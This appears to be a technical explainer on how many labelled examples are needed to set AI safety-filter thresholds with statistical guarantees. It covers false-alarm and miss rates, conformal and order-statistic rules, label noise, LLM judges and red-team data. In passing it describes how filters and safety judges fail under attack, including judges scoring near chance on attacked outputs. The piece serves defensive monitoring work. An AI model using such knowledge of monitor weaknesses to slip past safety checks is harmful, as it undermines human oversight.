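# How many examples it takes to set AI safety filter thresholds with a guarantee

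## What a filter threshold is and what a guarantee about it says

A safety filter is a program that decides whether to let each input to or output from an AI system through. Many filters have two parts, a score and a threshold. The score is a number that a trained model gives to a piece of text, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious text. The model may be a small classifier, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a larger model) or a second language model acting as judge. The threshold, written t, is the cut-off. The filter flags any text that scores above t, and a flag leads to a refusal, a block or a closer look by a more expensive model or a person. Training produces the score, but someone still has to choose t using a finite number of labelled examples. How many examples they need before they can trust that choice is a statistical question, with exact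 answers in the simplest cases and looser ones in others. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the classifiers "not yet at the standard" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

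Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The classifier gives the question a score of 0.62 because people who want to make toxic gas use similar words. If the threshold t is 0.80, the question passes and the user gets a useful answer about bleach and ammonia. If t is 0.50, the chatbot refuses to answer the same question.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built a monitor for language models from just these two parts and found it competitive with monitors that use more elaborate sequential tests. Their score measures safety, so their alarm goes off when the score falls below the cut-off. Flipping the score's sign gives the rule above.

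### Two error rates

The question about cleaners is harmless, so refusing it is a false alarm. Letting through a request from someone who does want to gas a neighbour is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the filter flags a harmless unit, and the miss rate is the probability that it fails to flag a harmful one. A unit is whatever counts as one independent example, such as a request, a conversation, or an agent's whole task. Each rate is measured on only one class, so an increase in attacks does not by itself change the false-alarm rate.

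Statisticians call the two mistakes type I and type II errors. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded the modern theory of hypothesis testing about a century ago, proposed capping the rate of one error and then making the other as rare as possible. The cap is the target rate, α. The earliest work listed in the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) that applies this idea to trained classifiers is a 2002 paper by Cannon and colleagues. The operator chooses which error to cap. For example, an operator may cap refusals of harmless questions in a consumer chatbot, or misses in a filter against bioweapons advice.

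Ten labelled requests illustrate the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and letting harmful ones through. The five harmless ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70. The five harmful ones score 0.30, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

| Threshold t | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
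| 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Raising t can remove false alarms but can't remove misses. No setting brings both to zero, because the harmless request at 0.70 scores higher than two of the harmful ones, and only a better classifier could fix that. The counts also change in jumps. Any t from 0.70 to just under 0.75 sorts the ten requests identically, and raising t to 0.80 adds a miss without removing any false alarms.

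### Why the rate on the tuning sample misleads

An operator who wants to avoid refusing harmless questions might set t at 0.70, where the measured false-alarm rate is 0%, but that is not a safe estimate of the rate for next week's users. Suppose one more harmless request arises in the same way as the five in the sample. Ignoring ties, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new request has a one-in-six chance of scoring above the other five. If the operator always sets t at the highest harmless score in the sample, the true false-alarm rate therefore averages about 17% over samples of five, even though the measured rate is 0% every time.

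Part of the problem is noise, because five requests is a very small sample. The rest is selection, because the operator chose 0.70 for how well it performed on these five requests, and a threshold chosen that way will on average perform worse on others.

Larger samples make the overshoot smaller, but not rare. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, in which the two classes' scores followed overlapping bell curves. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold whose measured false-alarm rate was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the measured rate over five portions of the data, did no better. More data would have brought the true rates closer to 5%, but roughly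 half would still have exceeded it, because the procedure leaves no margin below the limit.

Some overshoots have another cause. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing and tuned a threshold on validation emails to a 1% false-alarm rate, but the rate on test emails was 4.0%. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Tied scores are a more likely cause. The model used only 11 distinct scores, and when many emails score exactly at the threshold, a filter that flags scores "at or above" it flags all of them, while one that flags only scores "above" it flags none.

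A tuned threshold generalizes if its error rate on new draws from the same distribution is close to its error rate on the sample, or at least no higher than promised. A threshold that generalizes in this sense can still fail when the product launches in a new country or attackers learn to rephrase their requests, because the inputs then come from a different distribution.

### Exchangeable data and a frozen score

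The calibration sample is the set of n labelled examples used to set the threshold, kept separate from those used to train the score. The one-in-six argument required only that shuffling the five old requests and the new one would not change the probability of seeing those scores in that order. Data with this property are exchangeable. Independent and identically distributed data, where every unit comes from the same distribution and none influences another, are always exchangeable, but some dependent data are too. For example, 500 requests drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what remains for the next.

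Exchangeability and independence are easy to lose. A calibration sample from January and traffic from June may not be exchangeable, because the later messages may differ systematically from the earlier ones. Twenty messages from a single conversation are not independent of one another.

The operator must also freeze the classifier's score before calibration begins. *ReCIRC* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, assumes that the data used to fit the model are independent of both the calibration points and the test points. If the five harmless requests in the toy sample had also served as training data, training would have pushed their scores down. A threshold set just above those scores would then be too low for harmless requests outside the training data, and the false alarm rate would exceed the guaranteed limit.

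Bista and colleagues list the steps in order as train, validate, freeze, calibrate on separate legitimate data, and deploy. If a language model acts as the judge, rewording its prompt changes the scores, so the operator has to rescore the examples and calibrate again. The training data can come from anywhere. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, point out that only the calibration and test data need to share a distribution.

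### Three guarantees

Let R(t) be the true error rate at threshold t, either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate, and let R̂(t) be the same rate measured on the calibration sample. Let t̂ be the threshold the operator chooses. Because t̂ depends on the sample, both t̂ and R(t̂) are random. Guarantees differ in how they account for that randomness.

The average guarantee is

E[R(t̂)] ≤ α.

The expectation E runs over possible calibration samples. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simple rule for choosing the threshold achieves this for exchangeable data. The proof generalizes the one-in-six argument. Suppose the operator could also see the next unit, and set the threshold so that the average error over all n + 1 units was at most α. By exchangeability, the next unit is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected error would also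 be at most α. The operator can't see the next unit, so the rule counts it in advance as an error, which can only make the threshold more cautious. This last step works because the error only rises or only falls as t increases. For errors that can do both, the paper gives examples where the rule's expected error is arbitrarily close to the maximum possible.

The guarantee covers the average false-alarm rate across calibration samples, but an operator has only one sample, and its rate may be higher. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a book-length treatment, explains that the expectation is taken over the calibration data and the test point together. With t set at the highest of five independent harmless scores, the average false-alarm rate is 17%, but about 40% of samples give a threshold with a higher true rate than that, and about one in six give a rate above 30%.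 Bista and colleagues found a smaller spread with a fine-tuned classifier and a 1% target. When they calibrated on 100 legitimate emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some samples exceeded the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

The high-probability guarantee deals with this directly:

P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the failure probability, the chance of drawing a calibration sample that yields a bad threshold. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ. They trace this kind of guarantee to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, such as a region that contains 90% of future points with probability 99%. Tong and colleagues obtain the same kind of guarantee for classifiers that cap the false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues compare it with the average guarantee and say that it requires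 a more cautious threshold and, typically, a larger sample. In their tests on mathematical reasoning, the monitor with only the average guarantee caught more of the wrong answers, as one would expect.

This guarantee doesn't limit how far the error can exceed α when the calibration sample is unlucky, and the operator gets no warning that it is. The failure probability δ also applies to each calibration separately, so a team that recalibrates every month with δ at 10% could get about one bad threshold a year, and the guarantee would still hold.

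The uniform guarantee covers every setting at once:

P(|R̂(t) − R(t)| ≤ ε for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The additive error, ε, is the largest gap allowed between the measured rate and the true one. Because the guarantee holds for all thresholds at once, the operator may choose among them in any way, including by eye from a plot. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies a classical inequality of this type to a single safety threshold. With 1,000 safe examples and δ at 5%, the inequality gives an ε of about 4.3 percentage points. That is small enough to tell whether the false-alarm rate is nearer 10% or 30%, but close to useless for a target of 1%.

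A uniform guarantee also doesn't show that any setting is good, since the measured and true rates can be close to each other and both be very bad. An operator who needs to set only one threshold often doesn't need a guarantee this strong. Bates and colleagues note that when the error only rises or only falls as the threshold increases, a separate confidence bound at each threshold is enough to justify a threshold chosen from the data. Without that property, they write, a similar guarantee would need uniform convergence, the learning theory term for this third kind of statement.

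None of these methods for capping one error rate also caps the other. A filter that uses random scores can meet a 1% false-alarm target exactly by flagging 1% of all inputs, but it then misses 99% of the attacks. Real scores can also meet the target and still miss many attacks. When Bista and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's ten-valued phishing score to a 1% false-alarm target, the filter flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails but missed about 44% of the phishing and spam. They said they would reject that scorer for this task.

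### Tuning as a learning problem

Uniform guarantees come from statistical learning theory, the study of when a rule fitted to a sample holds up on new data. Theorists had applied it mainly to prediction rules. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) applied it to tuning algorithms in general. One of its motivating cases was CPLEX, a commercial optimization program whose reference manual describes 135 parameters that users "may need to experiment with".

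Their model has a fixed computational problem, an unknown distribution over instances of it, a set of candidate algorithms, and a cost for running each algorithm on each instance. The learner sees m independent instances and chooses an algorithm. It succeeds, which they call (ε, δ)-learning, if with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen algorithm's expected cost is within ε of the best in the set. For a safety filter, an instance is a labelled request, each value of the threshold t is a different algorithm, and the cost is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, or some weighting of false alarms and misses.

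If measured and true costs agree to within ε for every candidate, then the candidate with the lowest measured cost has a true cost within 2ε of the best possible among them. Its true cost may be up to ε higher than measured, and the best candidate's may be up to ε lower. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) adopts this model and proves bounds that hold however the parameters were tuned, whether by automated search or by hand. The number of instances required grows with the pseudo-dimension of the set of algorithms, a measure of how richly their costs can vary. Filters that differ only in a single threshold form about the simplest such set. Chains of classifiers with a threshold at each stage form a richer set, and their error does not necessarily move in one direction as the settings change.

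## Choosing the error to bound and collecting the examples

An operator has to decide what the threshold should achieve before labelling anything, because that determines which examples they need. They can give each kind of mistake a weight and look for the t with the lowest weighted total, or they can cap one error rate and get the other as low as the cap allows.

### A weighted cost or a cap

Let C₀ be the cost of a false alarm, C₁ the cost of a miss, and π the share of traffic that is harmful. The expected cost per exchange is

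π · C₁ · (miss rate) + (1 − π) · C₀ · (false-alarm rate).

If the score were an accurate probability of harm, the operator wouldn't need to tune the threshold. *Imbalanced classification* gives the threshold for this approach as C₀/(C₀ + C₁), above which flagging has a lower expected loss than passing. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (C₁ = 99C₀), the threshold is 0.01.

Few scores are that accurate, so operators usually search labelled data for the threshold t with the lowest weighted error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a search for probes on Google's Gemini models. The search gives a weight of 5 to miss rates, 2 to false-alarm rates on harmless inputs chosen to be difficult, and 50 to false-alarm rates on data that test for overtriggering. These weights apply to rates, so their effect on individual errors depends on how common harmful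 traffic is. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate treats one miss as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

Minimising a weighted cost suits an operator who can put a figure on each kind of error, because it allows slightly more of one error when that greatly reduces the other. By contrast, a filter capped at 0.1% false alarms stays there even if 0.12% would halve the misses. But nobody has a good figure for the cost of one missed request for bioweapons advice, π is uncertain too, and the best threshold depends on both. Minimising the total also puts no limit on either error rate, which is the main objection to it in *Imbalanced classification*. A cap is easier to write into a policy, but *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) points out that it can hold only with high probability.

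Setting a cap also requires only one class of examples. A false-alarm cap requires harmless examples, since attacks can't be used to measure how often the filter refuses ordinary questions. A miss cap requires harmful examples, which are much harder to get. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an operator would have to read about 10 million random exchanges to find 1,000 harmful ones. The other class is still needed to measure the rate of the other error at the chosen threshold.

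The harmless examples also have to resemble the harmless traffic the filter will receive. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often guard models block harmful prompts than harmless ones. For one text guard, the difference was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless prompts and 22 with harmless ones chosen to be hard, so its false-alarm rate was 65 points higher on the hard set. Setting the threshold to cap false alarms on the hard set would have made that guard far too lenient for everyday traffic.

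### Base rates and the share of flags that are right

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day and 0.01% of them are harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 80% detection raises about 1,000 false flags and 80 true ones, so only about 7% of its flags are right. Statisticians call this share the precision:

precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f),

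where d is the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Harmful share | False-alarm rate | Detection | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 44% |

Perfect detection would barely improve precision, while cutting false alarms tenfold would improve it a great deal. On a test set that is half harmful, the first filter in the table would have a precision of 99.9%, so precision on a benchmark is almost useless for predicting precision in deployment. The miss rate and the false alarm rate, however, stay the same when the share of harmful traffic changes, as long as the make-up of each class doesn't change.

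Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it sends the exchange to a slower classifier, 1,080 flags a day take very little computation to check. If it suspends an account, the operator wrongly suspends about 1,000 people a day.

When people review the flags, it may be easier to start by capping false alarms at a number they can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) scores systems for sorting security alerts by the share of attacks they find within 10 false positives a day. At a million exchanges a day, that limit would mean a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Five of its pipelines, each using a Gemini model, reached low false-positive rates by discarding real attacks. The share of attacks found fell from 53% before the model's stage to between 30% and 41% after it. In the pipeline the paper recommends, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 13.3 to 3.3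 a day and discarded no attacks. Either kind of pipeline can produce a low false-alarm rate, so the operator has to measure misses as well.

### Repeat users, near-duplicates and red teams

Imagine a calibration sample of 10,000 harmless requests from 500 users who sent 20 each. If the filter wrongly flags a nurse's first question about overdoses, it will probably flag the next one too, so the second question adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. When each cluster holds m units, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two units from the same cluster, n units are worth about

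n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, the 10,000 requests are worth about 1,500. If every user had sent the same message 20 times, ρ would be 1 and the sample would be worth 500.

Unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further, because m is then the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which gives heavy users extra influence. If 9,000 people send one request each and an automated script sends another 1,000, the 10,000 requests are equivalent to only about 320 independent ones at the same ρ.

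The formula corrects the width of an error bar but doesn't restore the exact guarantees, which need exchangeable units. A safer approach is to draw one request at random from each user. The error rate is then an average over users rather than requests, which may not be the rate the operator wants to cap. For agents, the operator must also choose whether to count single steps or whole tasks, a choice covered in a later section.

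Collections of attacks have the same problem, because people and programs produce many variants of the same attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, has 6,642 human-labelled model outputs, but they all come from 100 harmful requests put to four models with five attack methods. If ρ were 0.2 among outputs for the same request, the 6,642 outputs would be equivalent to fewer than 500 independent ones.

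Even without duplicates, red-team prompts (attacks that testers write to probe a system) are not a random sample of real attacks. Testers reuse published tricks, follow a list of topics, and keep what worked against some earlier model. Suppose a filter misses 1% of requests about violence and 20% of requests for fraudulent financial advice. On a red-team set with nine violent requests for every financial one, the miss rate is 2.9%. If real attacks have the opposite mix, it is 18.1%. A cap on the miss rate set with red-team data applies only to that set's mix of attacks, so it makes sense to report the rate separately for each category and attack method. Later sections cover two further problems, traffic that drifts and attackers who adapt to the filter.

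### Wrong labels

Production traffic is the obvious source of harmless examples, but reading it takes a lot of work, so an operator may treat the whole log as harmless even though it contains some misuse. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, worked out how this contamination affects a capped error rate. In one example, harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, harmful scores follow the same curve centred on 2, and 15% of the supposedly harmless set is harmful. The threshold that flags 5% of this contaminated set is 2.52. It flags only about 0.6% of the truly harmless inputs, well under the cap, but misses about 70% of the harmful ones. With clean labels, a threshold set to the same 5% cap would miss 36%.

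The damage depends on how much misuse there is relative to the target. If 0.01% of traffic is misuse and the target is 0.1%, misuse can account for at most a tenth of the flags, and the operator can ignore its effect. If 1% of traffic is misuse and the target is the same, the filter still flags only 0.1% of all traffic, so it can catch at most a tenth of the misuse, however good the score is.

Yao and colleagues also give a correction. Let m₀ be the truly harmless share of the examples labelled harmless, and m₁ the truly harmless share of those labelled harmful. At any threshold, the measured false-alarm rate exceeds the true one by

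(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (share of "harmful" set flagged − share of "harmless" set flagged).

For example, suppose 5% of each set is mislabeled and the filter flags 80% of the "harmful" set and 5% of the "harmless" set. The mislabeled examples add about 4.2 points to the measured false-alarm rate, so the true rate is about 0.8% and the operator can lower the threshold.

They tested this on 4,601 emails, mislabeling 5% of each class in the training data. They capped the false-alarm rate at 10% and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that cap. Without the correction, the rate almost never exceeded the cap, and a random forest classifier missed 15.2% of spam. With it, the rate exceeded the cap in 8% of runs, within the 10% allowed, and the classifier missed 12.0%. The correction is only safe if the operator doesn't overestimate the noise. In a simulation with 5% noise, assuming 7% caused the rate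 to exceed the cap in 46% of runs with the largest samples. Even unbiased estimates of the noise weren't good enough, so the method relies on experts to supply a figure they are sure is too low.

Labeling errors matter more in the harmful set, because miss targets tend to be small. Suppose 1% of the "harmful" set is really harmless and the operator wants to miss no more than 0.5%. A set of 1,000 examples then allows five misses but contains ten harmless examples, which score about as low as ordinary traffic. Even if the score separates the two classes perfectly, the filter has to flag at least five of those ten. That puts the threshold t near the middle of the harmless scores, so the filter flags about half of all harmless traffic.

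In general, if a share η of the "harmful" set is harmless and the miss target α is below η, the false-alarm rate is at least about 1 − α/η. A margin for sampling error raises it further. To guarantee the 0.5% target with a 5% failure probability, the operator can allow only two misses among the 1,000 examples (the next section explains the rule). The threshold then falls at the second-lowest of the ten harmless scores, and the filter flags about 80% of harmless traffic on average.

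This calculation assumes that the mislabelled examples score like ordinary traffic. Mistakes on borderline cases would score higher and affect t less. In both cases, the lowest-scoring "harmful" examples determine t, so a person should reread those. The reviewer should remove an example only if it is harmless, because removing examples for their low scores would delete the misses that the operator wants to count.

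### Model judges as labellers

Labelling by hand is slow, so many teams use a language model as the judge. These judges make enough mistakes to matter at the targets above. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 outputs. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs, but 43 (19%) of the 226 it called unsafe were harmless. In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, such as by explaining why the request was dangerous. An operator who used the judge's 226 outputs as a harmful set and aimed for a 1% miss rate would, by the formula above, flag about 95% of such refusals.

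*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found errors in the other direction. On 270 responses checked by two experts, its judge missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports these as 9.6% and 3.7% of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

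Attacks make judging much harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety judges on outputs from attacked models, half of them harmful and half harmless, and found accuracy only slightly better than chance. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped, because for one judge the probability of ranking a harmful output above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help either, and on some requests they were almost unanimously wrong. The audit covered only outputs that another judge had already called harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals, so accuracy on ordinary traffic should be higher. But people often build a harmful set in the same way, by running attacks and keeping what a judge flags. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally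 poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

A small human-labelled set can correct a judge's estimate of how many outputs are harmful. If the judge flags a share p of outputs, and people's labels show that it catches a share d of harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the true harmful share is about (p − f)/(d − f). For example, if a judge with 90% detection and 3% false alarms flags 5% of outputs, the true share is about 2.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, long used in disease screening, and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in d and f. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points wide. That example is favourable because the corrected estimate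 is zero and the interval can't extend below it. Ten points is also far too wide for checking a 0.5% miss rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. Its main simulation uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. If the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of non-failures, the system passes if its corrected failure rate is below about 19%. With only the 100 human labels, the rate would have to be below about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise the cutoff by about one percentage point. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates on the 100 human-labeled examples.

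Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. At a true rate near the 25% limit, a judge with 80% detection and 20% false alarms does not meet this condition, and the operator would do better to use the human labels alone. At a limit of 0.5%, even a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate does not meet it. The test is only approximately valid because it relies on bell-curve approximations, which they say may be imprecise for rare failures.

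These corrections adjust a total but not the individual labels, so operators can use them to audit a threshold but not to correct the labels in the sample that sets it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) works on individual verdicts. Its judge answers only when its uncertainty is below a cut-off, which is calibrated on human labels to keep the error rate among the answers under a chosen limit. If an operator builds a calibration sample this way, people have to label the cases on which the judge abstains, because dropping them would leave only easy examples. No correction helps with kinds of content missing from the human-labelled set, a limitation that *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges for its own method.

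### Unsafe outputs too rare to sample

A filter on outputs needs examples of unsafe outputs, which a well-trained model rarely produces. If a prompt yields an unsafe response one time in a million, ten responses will almost certainly all be safe. Recording the prompt as safe would be wrong, because the operator has learned only that the first failure comes after the tenth response.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates the time until an event such as death, even when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The paper defines a prompt's time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, T is at least 106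 with 90% probability. The aim is to predict a lower bound on T from a new prompt's text alone, so that the bound holds for at least 90% of prompts.

First they train a model to predict the quantiles of T. Each quantile is the number of responses by which a given share of first failures would have occurred. These predictions can be wrong, so they calibrate them on separate prompts. For each quantile level, they estimate the share of prompts whose first failure comes before the predicted number of responses, and they pick the highest level at which this estimate is no more than 10%.

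That estimate requires many responses, and the budget is limited. A run that stops before the predicted number without producing an unsafe response is wasted, and going past that number adds nothing. Their scheme therefore randomly gives each prompt either a full run or none, and ends a run early if an unsafe response appears. Each prompt that gets a run has weight 1/w, where w was its probability of getting one, to stand in for the prompts that got none. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the scheme chooses the probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. A prompt whose run needs four times as many responses gets half the chance, unless the budget is large enough to run both for certain. The operator has to set these probabilities before seeing any responses, and can't give extra runs to prompts that seem close to failing.

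The experiments used 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for measuring toxic completions. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generated about 30 million responses, and a toxicity classifier labelled them. With average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per calibration prompt, the method stayed close to the 90% target, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results, at about 86% with about 20,000 calibration prompts, weights of at most 2 and a 5% failure probability.

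The 90% is an average over all prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group chosen for its especially high or low bounds. An operator who exempts the prompts with the highest bounds from filtering therefore has no guarantee for those prompts. The method also treats the toxicity classifier's labels as correct. If the classifier wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that never produces anything toxic will appear to fail after 1,000 responses on average. If it misses some toxic responses, the bounds will be too high.

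## How many examples one threshold needs

Suppose an operator has n correctly labelled harmless examples, independent and typical of future traffic, and wants to cap the false-alarm rate at α. They sort the n scores from highest to lowest and set t equal to one of them. The filter flags only scores above t, so if t is the fifth-highest score, it flags four of the examples. The lowest safe position for t in the list depends on n, α and δ, not on the classifier.

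### The order-statistic rule

For the score of any harmless example, let U be the share of harmless traffic that scores higher. A score at the edge of the top 1% has a U of 0.01. If scores never tie, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because 10% of harmless traffic is in the top 10%, 20% is in the top 20%, and so on. This holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores.

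If t is the r-th highest of the n scores, the true false-alarm rate is the U of that score, which is the share of harmless traffic above t. Since the highest scores have the smallest U, the true rate is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers. Statisticians call a sorted value like this an order statistic. Its exact distribution is Beta(r, n − r + 1), with mean r/(n + 1). For the highest of five scores, the mean is one in six, as found earlier.

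The true rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r of the calibration scores come from the top α share of harmless traffic. Each score has probability α of coming from there, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

P(R(t̂) > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1.

The operator picks the largest r for which this sum is at most δ. If scores can tie, the sum is an upper limit on the failure probability, so the guarantee still holds, but the rule may be stricter than necessary.

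Tong and colleagues built this rule into an "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The algorithm splits the harmless data in half, trains the classifier on one half plus harmful examples, and sets t on the other half. On the simulated data sets where the naive rule broke its 5% cap about half the time, this algorithm kept to the cap at least 95% of the time. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) traces the mathematics to tolerance regions, which Wilks introduced in 1941, and to a 1945 paper by Scheffé and Tukey.

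To cap misses instead, the operator sorts the harmful scores and sets t at the r-th lowest. The example at t counts as a miss, because its score doesn't exceed t. With 1,000 harmful examples, a 0.5% target and a 5% failure probability, r can be 2, which has a 4% chance of failure, but not 3, which has a 12% chance. This is why the previous section set a limit of two misses. If harmful scores tie, the operator has to set t just below the r-th lowest score, or every harmful input with that score will get through.

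Setting a threshold under a false-alarm cap takes no harmful examples, because the lowest t that meets the cap also has the fewest misses. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, show that this works only for filters that operators can rank from strictest to most lenient. If a filter could flag either everything above a cut-off or everything below one, the operator would need harmful examples to choose between the two. In the worst case, no method using m harmful examples could then guarantee getting closer to the best miss rate than about 1/√m.

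### The smallest sample that works

The strictest choice is r = 1, with t at the highest harmless score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, so the rule works only if

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Target rate α | Minimum n, δ = 5% | Minimum n, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

Halving the target doubles the minimum, while cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% raises it by only about half. (Tong and colleagues' own discussion gives 45 for a 10% target with δ at 5%, but by their formula 45 belongs to a 5% target with δ at 10%.)

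No other rule can avoid this minimum without assuming something about the scores. Suppose every harmless request on one service scores below 0.5. A second service is the same except that slightly more than a share α of its harmless requests, from nurses asking about overdoses, score 0.95. With probability about (1 − α)^n, a sample from the second service contains none of the nurses' requests, and the operator can't tell which service it came from. If n is below the minimum, this happens with probability greater than δ. An operator who always set t below 0.95 after seeing such a sample would break the guarantee on the second service. To keep the guarantee, they must sometimes leave t at 0.95 or higher even on the first service, where 0.5 would be safe.

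Meeting the minimum doesn't make the filter useful. When t is the highest harmless score, one odd request can determine the threshold. With 2,995 examples and a 0.1% target, the true false-alarm rate averages 0.033%, only a third of what the operator was willing to accept.

How many harmful inputs the filter misses depends on the classifier. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. An operator who knew both curves could catch 64% of harmful inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 59 harmless examples, the operator sets t at the highest harmless score, and the filter typically catches about 39%. With 1,000 examples, the operator can set t at the 39th-highest score, and the filter typically catches about 59%.

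Operators who cap misses have the hardest time reaching the minimum, because harmful examples are scarce. Tong and colleagues had the same problem with data from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts state-led mass killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations came before a mass killing began, and half of those were needed to train the score. The remaining 30 are too few for a 5% cap on missed killings with 95% confidence. They suggest that a 20% cap with 90% confidence might be reasonable, which requires only 11 such observations.

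The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer data set with 31 patients in the class they want to protect, where the order-statistic rule needs at least 59. They assume that each class's measurements follow bell curves and derive a threshold that has no minimum sample size. The guarantee then depends on the tail of the assumed curve, which is the part a small sample gives the least information about. A safety filter with a target of 0.1% would rely heavily on that assumption being right.

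### Ten thousand exchanges and a 0.1% target

Suppose an operator has 10,000 independent harmless exchanges and sets a 0.1% target and a 5% failure probability. On average, 10 of the exchanges will come from the top 0.1% of harmless traffic, but a particular sample may have 5 or 15. The binomial sum gives the risk for each choice of t.

| Position of t among harmless scores | Flags in calibration | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% |
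|---|---|---|
| 4th-highest | 3 | 1.0% |
| 5th-highest | 4 | 2.9% |
| 6th-highest | 5 | 6.7% |
| 10th-highest | 9 | 46% |
| 11th-highest | 10 | 58% |

The operator can allow at most four flags. With t at the fifth-highest score, the true false-alarm rate averages 0.05%, and in 90% of samples it is between about 0.02% and 0.09%. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that range means about 200 to 900 false alarms a day, below the target's limit of 1,000.

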